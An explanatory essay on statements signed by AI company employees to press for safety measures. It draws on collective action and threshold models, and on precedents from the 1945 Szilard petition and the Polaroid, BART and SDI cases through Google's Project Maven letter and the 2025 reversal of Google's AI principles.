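# Safety statements signed by AI company employees: precedents, organisation and limits

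## How an employee-signed statement is meant to work

An employee-signed statement is a public or internal text that current or former employees sign together to ask their employer, a government or a court for something. Atomic scientists circulated such texts in 1945, as did technology workers in 2018. Staff of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, now use them to press for safety measures. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research.

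Employers and governments do not have to act on a statement signed by employees. The practice therefore relies on a theory, mostly unstated, about why they would act on one and why employees would risk signing it. Social scientists developed much of that theory decades ago in work on unions, riots and declining firms, and some parts fit AI companies better than others.

### What sets it apart

Employees who sign a safety statement act together, and most expect to keep their jobs, unlike an engineer who resigns alone over a safety dispute. Whistleblowers disclose a particular danger or offence, usually to a regulator or another recipient specified by law. Because a signed statement may contain only a judgement and a request, whistleblower law may not cover the people who sign it. Unlike strikers, who stop work until they get an answer, signers carry on working, though they may hint that they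 could stop.

A safety statement signed by a company's employees looks much like an open letter from outsiders, but the company depends on the people who signed it. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a history of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers, reports that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. A letter of that kind brings expertise and numbers, but no single company depends on its signatories.

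What signers can get depends on whom they address. An employer can grant a request outright by dropping a contract or changing a policy, but it cannot slow its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* points to this difficulty when it describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A government can bind every company in its jurisdiction. Employees can address a court through an amicus brief, a submission by people who are not parties to a case but want to inform its decision. Judges don't have to respond to the brief, and it helps only if somebody has already brought a suitable case.

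### Routes to influence

Employees know things that outsiders do not, such as how a model behaved in testing or how much computing time the safety team gets, but they often cannot publish the evidence. Belfield notes that technology companies widely use non-disclosure agreements, which restrain people even after they leave. A signature can partly stand in for the missing evidence, because well-paid employees are unlikely to risk their careers over a worry they do not hold. On this reasoning, a signature is stronger evidence when signing is riskier. An engineer risks much less if the chief executive has also signed, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did with *Pacing the Frontier*, so readers learn less from the engineer's signature than they would if management had opposed the letter.

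A statement also shows employees what their colleagues think. Many may worry in private while assuming that everyone else is content. An anonymous survey would show them how many others are worried, but a public list also shows who agrees, and everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave it as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. In practice, it helps employees organise further conversations or letters because they already know who agrees.

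Many statements carry an implied threat to leave. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of reacting to an organisation in decline: exit, which means leaving it, and voice, which means speaking up in the hope of repairing it. When someone leaves, managers may never learn why. Voice gives them more information, but it takes effort and invites reprisals. Managers listen more closely to people who could easily go elsewhere, but each departure leaves one fewer person to speak up, and those who care most tend to leave first. Brookings' *Researchers united* observes that some AI company employees have resigned after finding that they could not affect their company's direction, and that others, often with similar ideas, will take their places. It recommends that researchers organise while they are still at their companies.

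How much the threat is worth depends on bargaining power, which Belfield defines as the ability to impose losses on the other side if it doesn't agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. In 2020 Belfield judged that AI staff had a good deal of bargaining power because their skills were scarce, companies could not run with only a few staff, and firms that sell to the public fear bad publicity. Low union membership and non-disclosure agreements weakened their position. Belfield also cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5 per cent of technology workers generally. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), frequent departures interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and leave companies paying repeatedly for the same small group of people.

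There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. First, researchers may not stay scarce. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* points out that researchers who succeed in automating AI research will lose their leverage first, and *AI safety has 12 months left* guesses that safety researchers may stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. Second, the threat to leave gives power to whoever is hardest to replace, whether or not they use it for safety. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a pause would fall hardest on the staff who build new capabilities, who also have the most standing among their colleagues. If they would rather join a competitor than sit idle, their threat to leave gives managers a reason not to pause.

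The last way a statement can work is by influencing officials. Legislators who propose limits on AI can expect to be told that politicians do not understand the technology. Signatures from people who build it weaken that objection and give the legislators some political cover. That cover helps only those who already want to act, however. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has largely resisted binding regulation and sees slowing down as a threat in itself, because it believes China would not pause.

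### Why people who agree may still not sign

Most of a company's staff may want a stronger safety policy and still not ask for it. This is the kind of collective action problem that Olson (1965) described in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Every employee benefits if the policy is adopted, including those who kept quiet, but only those who ask bear the burden of asking. One more signature will almost never decide the matter, so a self-interested employee does best to let others sign. If everyone reasons this way, nobody signs, even if they all want the policy.

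Olson described two ways that groups can overcome this problem. Small groups can manage because each member gets a noticeable share of the benefit and the others notice who holds back. *Collective action*, a dictionary entry (Olson, 2008), gives the example that one of ten identical members receives a tenth of whatever their own effort produces, while one of a million receives a millionth. Large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. A union that can make membership a condition of employment has a strong one. The organisers of a letter have little to offer beyond the good opinion of colleagues. That may still matter in AI research, since Olson thought social pressure works in small groups and in large ones made up of many small groups, and a laboratory of small teams is close to that description. Olson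 also observed that highly trained professionals usually organise before less skilled workers do.

Self-interest is a questionable premise here. Hirschman later objected that people sometimes value taking part in a public cause for its own sake, and someone who fears a catastrophe from AI is unlikely to be thinking about a pay rise. But even such a person needs to know how many others will sign, because they may gladly take some risk for a letter that might work and refuse the same risk for a letter with four names on it.

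### The threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter models how people's decisions to act depend on how many others act. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also lists strikes and suggests that teachers without tenure will have higher thresholds than teachers with it. At an AI company, an engineer on a work visa might likewise have a higher threshold than a co-founder.

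Suppose a company has 100 employees, who can all see a letter and its signatures. Each employee has a threshold, which is the number of signatures needed before they will sign. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each. The employee with threshold 0 signs first, which is enough for the employee with threshold 1. Their two signatures are enough for the employee with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

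If the employee with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and had threshold 2 instead, the first employee would still sign, but nobody would be willing to sign second, and the letter would stop at one name. The average threshold in the company would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals think from what a group does. This applies directly to petitions, where a short list of names is weak evidence that few people agree.

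Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Everyone joins only if, for every number L from 0 to 99, more than L people have thresholds of L or lower. The altered company fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower. Granovetter found that a small change in thresholds can also greatly change participation when the thresholds follow a bell curve. With the curve centred on 25, participation jumped from about six people out of 100 to nearly all of them as the standard deviation rose past about 12.2.

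Real employees don't follow their thresholds this strictly, and that can help a statement gather signatures. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people will probably, but not certainly, act once their threshold is met, and occasionally act before it. A little of this randomness let participation spread past gaps that would otherwise have stopped it, and the effect grew with the size of the group. So the prediction that a statement would collapse to a single signature is probably too pessimistic for a company with thousands of staff, though the statement would still depend on early signers.

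### Conditional signatures

Organisers can also deal with the gap by using conditional signatures, which count, or become public, only if a set number of other people sign too. Suppose someone the staff trust collects signatures privately and will publish the letter only when there are 50. In the altered company, exactly 50 people have thresholds of 49 or less. Each of them knows that their name will appear beside at least 49 others or not at all, so all 50 can sign. Once the letter is published, the employee with threshold 50 signs, then the employee with threshold 51, and so on through the rest of the staff.

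Requiring 50 signatures can keep a statement from appearing. If the employee with threshold 49 in the original company hesitates and wants 50 others, only 49 people can sign safely. The statement then does not appear, although an open letter would have collected those 49 names.

Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, works out when the arrangement beats open signing. The model begins with a core of people who will sign in any case and asks what the undecided will do. Let w be the share of the undecided who must join before publication, A the average cost of appearing on a list shorter than the minimum, B the average cost of appearing on a longer one, and k the trouble of signing, which people bear even if the letter never comes out. The advantage of the conditional letter is then

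w(A − B) − k/(1 − w).

In one of Cashman's illustrations, w is 0.625, A is 0.55, B is 0.15 and k is 0.06. Protection from being on a short list adds 0.25 and the burden of signing subtracts 0.16, leaving a gain of 0.09. The conditional letter only adds trouble if a long list is no safer than a short one, so that A equals B, or if the core is already large enough to trigger publication. A higher minimum protects signers better, but it also raises w, which makes publication harder to reach and increases the deduction for the burden of signing.

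Cashman's argument for the undecided to join works only if the core can reach the minimum in favourable conditions. Signers must also trust whoever holds the list, since someone posing as an organiser could pass every name to the employer. Some people may sign and then disown the text. If signers need 50 colleagues who will stand firm and as many as ten might recant, the holder should wait for 60 signatures.

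All this is theory, and Cashman proposes experiments to test it. The limited practical experience looks mixed. *CollAction history and lessons learned*, written by the organisers of a website for conditional pledges, reports that a substantial part of their participants joined because they knew others would. Other participants felt inspired to do something they had already planned, or found it more fun in a group.

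### What the model leaves out

In Granovetter's model of crowd behaviour, each person's threshold reflects the punishment they expect, but there is no employer who can dismiss the first few signers as a warning to the rest. Cashman gives retaliation a larger role and explains why numbers might protect people. Punishing a group takes managerial time and political capital, and its members can document what happens to them. Cashman concedes, however, that a larger group is no safer if the employer can punish each extra signer just as easily, and that it may provoke a harsher response. Cashman also notes evidence from Hong Kong that others' participation can discourage people from taking part. Legal protection would change how people weigh these risks, mainly those who sign early.

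People also give some signatures more weight than others. Granovetter gives the example of a person who will join once 50 per cent of a crowd has acted. If 48 people in a crowd of 100 have acted, that person stays out. But if they have 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have acted, and count each friend twice, they perceive 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and join. A respected chief scientist's signature could likewise carry extra weight in a research department, which is one reason to approach senior people first.

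The model also treats the text as fixed, but in practice people argue over the wording, and every change shifts the thresholds. A sharper demand may win over the most worried staff but lose ten colleagues who would have signed something milder. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought *Pacing the Frontier* had gone about as far as it could without losing signers. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of names alone whether a long list reflects broad alarm or careful drafting.

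### Five questions for any statement

Statements differ so much in wording and setting that a count of signatures is a poor way to compare them. Five questions do better.

1. **What did the signers ask for, and of whom?** An employer can cancel a contract in an afternoon. A request for an international agreement may take years, and no company can grant it.
2. **What share of the staff signed, and how senior were they?** Five hundred names mean one thing in a firm of 5,000 and another in a firm of 50,000. Senior signers bring authority, though they may also be the people whom the letter ought to be addressing.
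3. **What could the signers withhold?** It might be their labour, specialised knowledge or public support for the company. Former employees can no longer withhold work, but they may be freer to talk.
4. **What changed?** A decision that follows a letter need not result from it, since managers may have been planning it already or responding to customers and the press.
5. **Did the change last?** A company can usually withdraw on its own a promise that it made on its own, so its conduct a year or two later is better evidence than the announcement.

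## Precedents in weapons research, industry and government science

Scientists, factory staff and civil servants organised against their employers' decisions long before AI companies existed. Some circulated petitions or promised to refuse work, while others never signed anything. Most of these cases are old enough to tell what changed and whether it lasted. That is still hard to tell for a letter published in July 2026.

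### The atomic scientists, 1945 and 1946

In the spring of 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, was close to succeeding. Its Chicago laboratory had already finished its main job, proving that a chain reaction and plutonium production would work. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) notes that the Chicago scientists had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at the other sites.

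On 11 June a committee of seven of them set out those thoughts in a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before using it in war. Much of its case was strategic. A surprise attack on Japan would shock the countries whose trust America needed for an agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. Even if no agreement was possible, delaying the race would give America time to extend its lead. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the proposal.

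Leo Szilard, a member of the committee, then appealed to President Truman. His first draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), drew 59 signatures, but colleagues objected to the wording and he toned it down. The final text of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Seventy people in Chicago signed it, including the physicist Eugene Wigner and an assistant director, but about 20 were junior scientists or research assistants.

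At Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, another 67 people signed a version that asked for a demonstration, and then the army stopped the petition from circulating. At Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting names. Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge and later went through the archive file, counts about 152 signatures across three versions (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*).

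It is hard to say what share of the staff this was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains that the army told workers only what their jobs required, and that many did not know they were building a bomb. The signers also had very little left to withhold, because the first test explosion took place on 16 July, the day before the final text.

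Colleagues persuaded Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and Gest traces what happened to it. On 19 July Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, one of the four physicists on the advisory panel that had turned down the Franck Report. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. It reached the office of the Secretary of War on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and an assistant filed it as secret. According to a 1946 War Department memorandum, it went no further because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the President was abroad, and the scientists had given their views through the advisory panel.

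Nichols had also attached a covering letter, in which he cited a poll of the Chicago scientists to argue that the papers generally supported the existing plans. Fifteen per cent had chosen whatever military use would be most effective, and 46 per cent had chosen a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Nichols later added the two together and reported that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb. In 1960 a magazine grouped the same 46 per cent with those who preferred a demonstration in America, and reported that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration first. The question was worded loosely enough to allow both readings, which helped Nichols use the poll against the petition.

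Some signers probably suffered for signing. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* records that Groves was already looking for grounds to act against Szilard in early July. He found none. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers worked on weapons after the war, many because they could not get security clearance and others because they objected to the work. Officials also drew up lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, whose website carries the text of Szilard's petition, thinks the lists were meant for retaliation, which is plausible but an inference.

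The scientists had much more success a few months later. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a commission to run atomic energy, allowed military officers to hold its top posts, and imposed prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House committee at first allowed one day of hearings. According to the science writer Daniel Garisto, the four main project sites sent people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. The campaigners had also founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, which had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*.

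The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives much of the credit to the scientists and allies such as the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation. They did not get everything they wanted. The Senate added a military liaison committee, the president could order the commission to hand over weapons, and international control was never established.

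The situation in 1946 differed from that of July 1945 partly because there was less secrecy, so scientists could talk to newspapers and voters. The bill also needed votes, whereas the President alone could decide to bomb Japan. AI company staff start from a position closer to that of the scientists in 1946. They can publish a letter without first giving it to their managers, even if confidentiality agreements prevent them from including the evidence.

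### Polaroid and South Africa, 1970 to 1977

Polaroid's staff had no state secrets to keep, and the company depended on its public reputation. In 1970 two employees at the camera company's Massachusetts headquarters, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, noticed a sample identity card for a South African mining department on a notice board. Dissent's *When Polaroid Workers Fought Apartheid* recounts how they found that the South African government used Polaroid equipment to make passbooks, the internal passports that black South Africans had to carry under apartheid.

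With a few colleagues they formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. On 8 October they demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa completely, announce its position in both countries and give its South African profits to African liberation groups (Contreas, 1971, *Actions at Polaroid*). A handful of employees ran the campaign, with the support of a rally of about 200 people but without a long list of signatures.

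Polaroid partly met the campaigners' demands in two weeks. On 6 October it told staff it had no indication that the government used its identification system for apartheid. Later that month it promised to stop selling anything that might go into the passbook programme, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970). The campaigners still wanted full withdrawal and called for a boycott. In January 1971 the company announced what it called an experiment, in which it would stay in South Africa, sell nothing to the government, and get its distributor there, Frank and Hirsch, to pay and promote black workers better.

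On 9 February 1971 Polaroid warned staff in a memo that publicly backing a boycott was misconduct and could get them dismissed. The next day it suspended Hunter and Clyde Walton, a sales employee, and two weeks later it dismissed them. This account comes from *Polaroid Fires Workers* (Rubenzahl, 1971), an article in a magazine allied with the campaign. Polaroid had no union, so the two could appeal only to the company's own officers. According to Dissent, Williams had already resigned in protest, but African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* reports that the company dismissed him.

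Almost seven years later, a delivery note led Polaroid to pull out of South Africa. The note recorded a delivery of film to the bureau that ran the passbook system, and Indrus Naidoo, a former employee of Frank and Hirsch, had arranged for a copy to reach the United States in 1975. Southern Africa (1978), an anti-apartheid magazine, reports that Naidoo's information went to a campaign group and then to the *Boston Globe*, which publicised it in November 1977. Polaroid's own investigators confirmed that the distributor had billed the government through a Johannesburg pharmacy and delivered the goods in unmarked cartons. The company cut its business ties with the country on 21 November, the date given by GBH's *Say Brother; Polaroid in South Africa*.

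How much credit the employees deserve for the withdrawal is arguable. Leaving South Africa cost Polaroid little by then, because sales there were less than $5 million a year, while the company had sold $453 million worth of goods in America alone in 1969. The death of the activist Steve Biko a few weeks earlier had also made any business in South Africa harder to defend. The Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1971) said in a press release that its boycott had cost the company $15 million in sales, but that is the campaign's own figure.

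The employees helped to win the 1971 promise not to sell to the government. Because of that promise, Naidoo's note proved that the company's policy had failed, rather than just recording an ordinary sale. Staff of AI companies might take this as a reason to ask for promises specific enough for an outsider to check.

### The BART engineers, 1972

Hunter and Walton lost their jobs for campaigning in public. Three engineers at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a publicly owned railway then being built around San Francisco, also lost their jobs, even though they had tried to stay out of the newspapers.

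Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder worried about how BART was supervising work on its control systems, especially the system that would run the trains automatically. Unger reconstructs the case from letters, memos and press reports in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Hjortsvang had sent written warnings since 1969, and in one he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Managers did little about the warnings and told Blankenzee not to become a troublemaker.

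Late in 1971 the three engineers went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, and Helix went to the press. In Gordon Friedlander's account, Hjortsvang says he had thought this would hurt their proposals most. The board voted ten to two to back management. In early March 1972 BART told the engineers to resign, and dismissed them when they refused.

The men's concerns soon proved justified. On 2 October, three weeks after passenger service began, a control failure sent a train past the station at Fremont and injured several people. A state investigation and a panel of distinguished engineers also broadly confirmed the concerns.

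The engineering societies helped the public more than they helped the engineers. Bruder had telephoned the California Society of Professional Engineers before the dismissals, and its report to the state senate led to an investigation by the legislature. The legislature's report did not mention the three men. The society considered going to court for them but never did. Roy Anderson, who wrote the society's report, later asked in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974) whether such bodies could protect engineers who put public safety first, and answered "probably no".

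The three engineers sued BART for $885,000, and in January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed an amicus brief in the case. The IEEE argued that an engineer's contract includes an unwritten duty to protect public safety, so an employer who dismisses someone for honouring that duty breaks the contract. BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly $75,000. The engineers accepted because they were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely denying to managers that they were behind Helix's intervention. The court therefore never ruled on the IEEE's argument. One member complains in ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics* that the institute stepped in only after the dismissals, in this case and two later ones, and then restricted such support.

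Three people are easy to fire, which fits Cashman's point that punishing a larger group takes more effort. An open letter would also have helped because people who have signed their names have nothing to deny. But BART also answered to a public board and a state legislature, which could order an inquiry and compare the warnings with the facts. A private AI company may not answer to anyone with that power.

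### Refusing Star Wars money, 1985 and 1986

Signers of a refusal pledge promise to give something up themselves, whatever anyone else decides, while a request leaves the decision to its recipient. The largest such pledge by American scientists in the 1980s concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a space-based defence against nuclear missiles, which critics called Star Wars.

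Researchers at Cornell and the University of Illinois started the pledge in 1985. The American Physical Society quotes the signers' promise "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985) reports that by October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and that most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them.

By May 1986 the organisers had counted 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students as signatories. They claimed majorities in 59 physics departments, as reported in Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They also told reporters that 57 per cent of the faculty in the 20 top-ranked physics departments had signed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. No other case here comes close in the share of people who signed or in their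 seniority.

The Pentagon said the boycott made no difference. James Ionson, chief scientist of the SDI office, told the Los Angeles Times that the vast majority of signers worked in fields the programme did not need. A spokesman added that researchers had sent the office 3,000 unsolicited proposals early in 1986, and that it could fund only a tenth of them. Officials had reason to play down the boycott, but Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who presented the signature counts, also conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work. When there are ten proposals for every grant, a boycott by thousands of scientists mostly changes who gets the money.

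The pledge was meant to deny the programme prestige as well as researchers. An early version, which Physics Today printed in July 1985, stressed that SDI depended on individual scientists and engineers. The wording that the American Physical Society quotes focuses more on reputation. On this view, a researcher who took the money would lend a university's name to the programme just when its supporters wanted prestigious names to show Congress, so the pledge could work even if someone else took the grant. An effect on Congress is much harder to test than a shortage of researchers, because Congress had plenty of other reasons to hesitate over an expensive weapons programme.

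Scientists in industrial and government laboratories could not easily join the pledge because they had little control over where their funding came from. *Physics Today* observed that for some of them, signing might amount to a promise to resign. These scientists instead wrote *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked legislators to limit SDI to exploratory research. Its sponsors included Robert Wilson, a Nobel prizewinner at AT&T Bell Labs.

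The request was probably closer to what most physicists thought than the promise to take no SDI money at all, which went well beyond their views. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hired a polling firm to question 549 physicists chosen at random. They considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21.

Refusal also caused trouble between colleagues and with the funder. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the worries about SDI but urged "extreme caution" about restraining university research and pressuring other researchers. Donald Hicks, an under-secretary of defence, told the Senate that he was not particularly interested in funding even basic research by people who spoke out against the department's aims.

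### Federal agency staff in 2025

Within three months in 2025, employees of three US agencies published declarations against the Trump administration's cuts and policies. Staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, published the first, the *Bethesda Declaration*, in June. It asked the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, to restore research grants that the agency had ended for political reasons. About 90 people signed by name and some 250 more supported it anonymously. Bhattacharya, who had co-written a dissenting declaration on pandemic policy in 2020, disputed parts of the text but called respectful dissent productive and later met some of the signers. But in November the NIH put one of the main organisers, Jenna Norton, on leave.

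Staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published their *Declaration of Dissent* three weeks after the NIH text. They may have judged the risk by Bhattacharya's mild response. Within days the EPA put about 140 signatories on leave, and at the end of August it began dismissing some of them.

The *Katrina Declaration* followed in August, warning Congress that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was losing its ability to handle a major disaster. About 180 current and former FEMA employees signed it, but only about 35 gave their names. FEMA put most of the named signers on leave the next day. In December it let 14 of them return, but the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, reversed the decision almost at once.

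Signers had little way of knowing how their agency would respond, since all three agencies belonged to the same administration. Anonymity protected signers at FEMA, where everyone suspended was among the roughly one-fifth who had given their names. It also weakened the list as evidence, because readers could not see who most of the signers were or how senior they were.

### Staff who own shares and can join a rival

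People who worked on atomic weapons or federal disaster relief had few other places to do the same job. Even the BART engineers may have struggled to find new jobs. Unger reports that Blankenzee alleged BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him. By contrast, an AI researcher who loses a job over a letter can often find another at a competitor, which ought to make signing easier.

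A researcher at an AI company is in much the same position as the Bell Labs scientists, with one employer and little say over which projects it pays for, so a serious refusal may well end in resignation. Refusing is less useful if the researcher then joins a rival and the work continues there. To avoid this, a pledge would have to cover several companies, and people at each would need some assurance that the others would keep to it.

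But the SDI office had ten proposals for every grant it could pay for, while Belfield thought that AI companies had trouble replacing their specialists. If the few people who understood a particular training method all declined to use it, they might delay a project in a way that thousands of professors could not, though none of these five cases tests that possibility.

Many AI company employees own shares in their employers, unlike the government scientists and transit engineers. A campaign like the Polaroid boycott would therefore cost them money if it worked. Those whose shares have already made them rich can better afford to be dismissed, but colleagues who would lose shares by leaving have more reason to keep quiet. Ownership also affects what people are willing to ask for. If one company stopped alone, it would lose business to its rivals and the signers' shares could fall sharply, whereas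 a government rule for every company would leave their employer's competitive position roughly unchanged.

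## Technology workers' letters to their employers, 2018 to 2025

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to a military contract. Two months after the letter became public, the company said it would not renew the contract. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025. The case is the best-known test of what well-paid staff with other job offers can win from an employer.

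### Project Maven

In April 2017 the US Department of Defense launched Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google won a contract to supply AI tools for it that September. The Intercept and the technology site Gizmodo revealed the deal in March 2018. The Intercept (2018) reports that Google tried to conceal its role by working through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. Executives played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Global News reported that Google insisted its technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

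Staff responded with a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to The Washington Times (2018).

On 4 April, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. By June the total had passed 4,600, according to Firstpost. Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018) put the first 3,100 at just under 5 per cent of the workforce, so even at 4,600 more than nine in ten employees had not signed.

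Firstpost reports that at least 13 employees resigned in protest. In June, nine influential engineers in the cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win sensitive military work. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) includes this refusal in a list of protests. More than 700 academics signed their own letter.

On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. The signers had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google let it run to its end.

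The evidence that employee protest influenced Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract is stronger than the evidence for the effect of most employee letters. Managers rarely admit that a protest changed a decision, but Greene came close when she said that Google would not by then have chosen to pursue Maven, because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that the company hoped to head off a rebellion by its staff.

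The press deserves part of the credit, though its share is hard to separate from the employees'. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, employees leaked Maven to reporters and signed the letter after the stories appeared. Without the leak, most of the signers would probably not have known about the project.

Google could also afford to give up the contract. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $111 billion in 2017, so even $250 million a year would have been roughly 0.2 per cent of revenue. But Greene's division had wanted to use Maven to get into government cloud computing, which Amazon and Microsoft dominated, and dropping it put that goal at some risk. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir.

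### The AI Principles and their reversal

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its *AI Principles*, which set out seven objectives for its AI work and four kinds of application it would not pursue. The principles ruled out weapons and other technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. They also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, except where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

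Pichai described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern research and products, as Digital Trends reported. The list "may evolve", according to the same document. The principles also fell short of the ban on warfare technology that the signers wanted. Pichai said Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, a news agency report from that week. It is unclear whether the principles would have excluded Maven, since Google maintained that labelling objects in video was not offensive and the decision was Google's alone.

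Google's AI principles had some effect. In October 2018 the company stopped bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, and that its government certifications did not cover parts of the contract.

Employees still had to find out about each new project and oppose it separately. In August 2018 they learned from the press that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and they wrote another letter. Belfield quotes two anonymous employees who complained that relying on staff to catch each dubious project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google eventually abandoned Dragonfly, but members of Congress and the US vice-president had attacked it too.

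In 2019 Google appointed an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list 2,556 employees who asked Google to remove one member, the head of a conservative think tank, over her views on gay and transgender people and on immigration. Google dissolved the whole council within days. The protest thus eliminated one of the few bodies through which outsiders might have commented on how Google applied its principles, although the council could only advise.

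In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter arguing that military work conflicted with Google's AI principles and DeepMind's mission. The letter, which TIME magazine reported on that August, followed press reports about Google's cloud contracts with Israel. It asked managers to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using DeepMind's technology through Google Cloud, to cut off any that were, and to create a body to prevent such use in future.

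DeepMind's chief operating officer told a staff meeting that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. That commitment did not cover what Google Cloud's customers might do with DeepMind's AI, and signers told TIME that they had received no meaningful response. They faced a harder task than the Maven signers because the Israeli contract, Project Nimbus, was worth $1.2 billion and DeepMind did not run the cloud business. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, reports that companies have also begun to add contract clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers.

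On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still online on 30 January. Google announced the change in a post, *Responsible AI*, arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition. It promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether benefits substantially outweighed risks. Both tests were already in the 2018 text. The revision removed the separate commitments on weapons and surveillance, which outsiders could check more easily than a weighing of benefits against risks.

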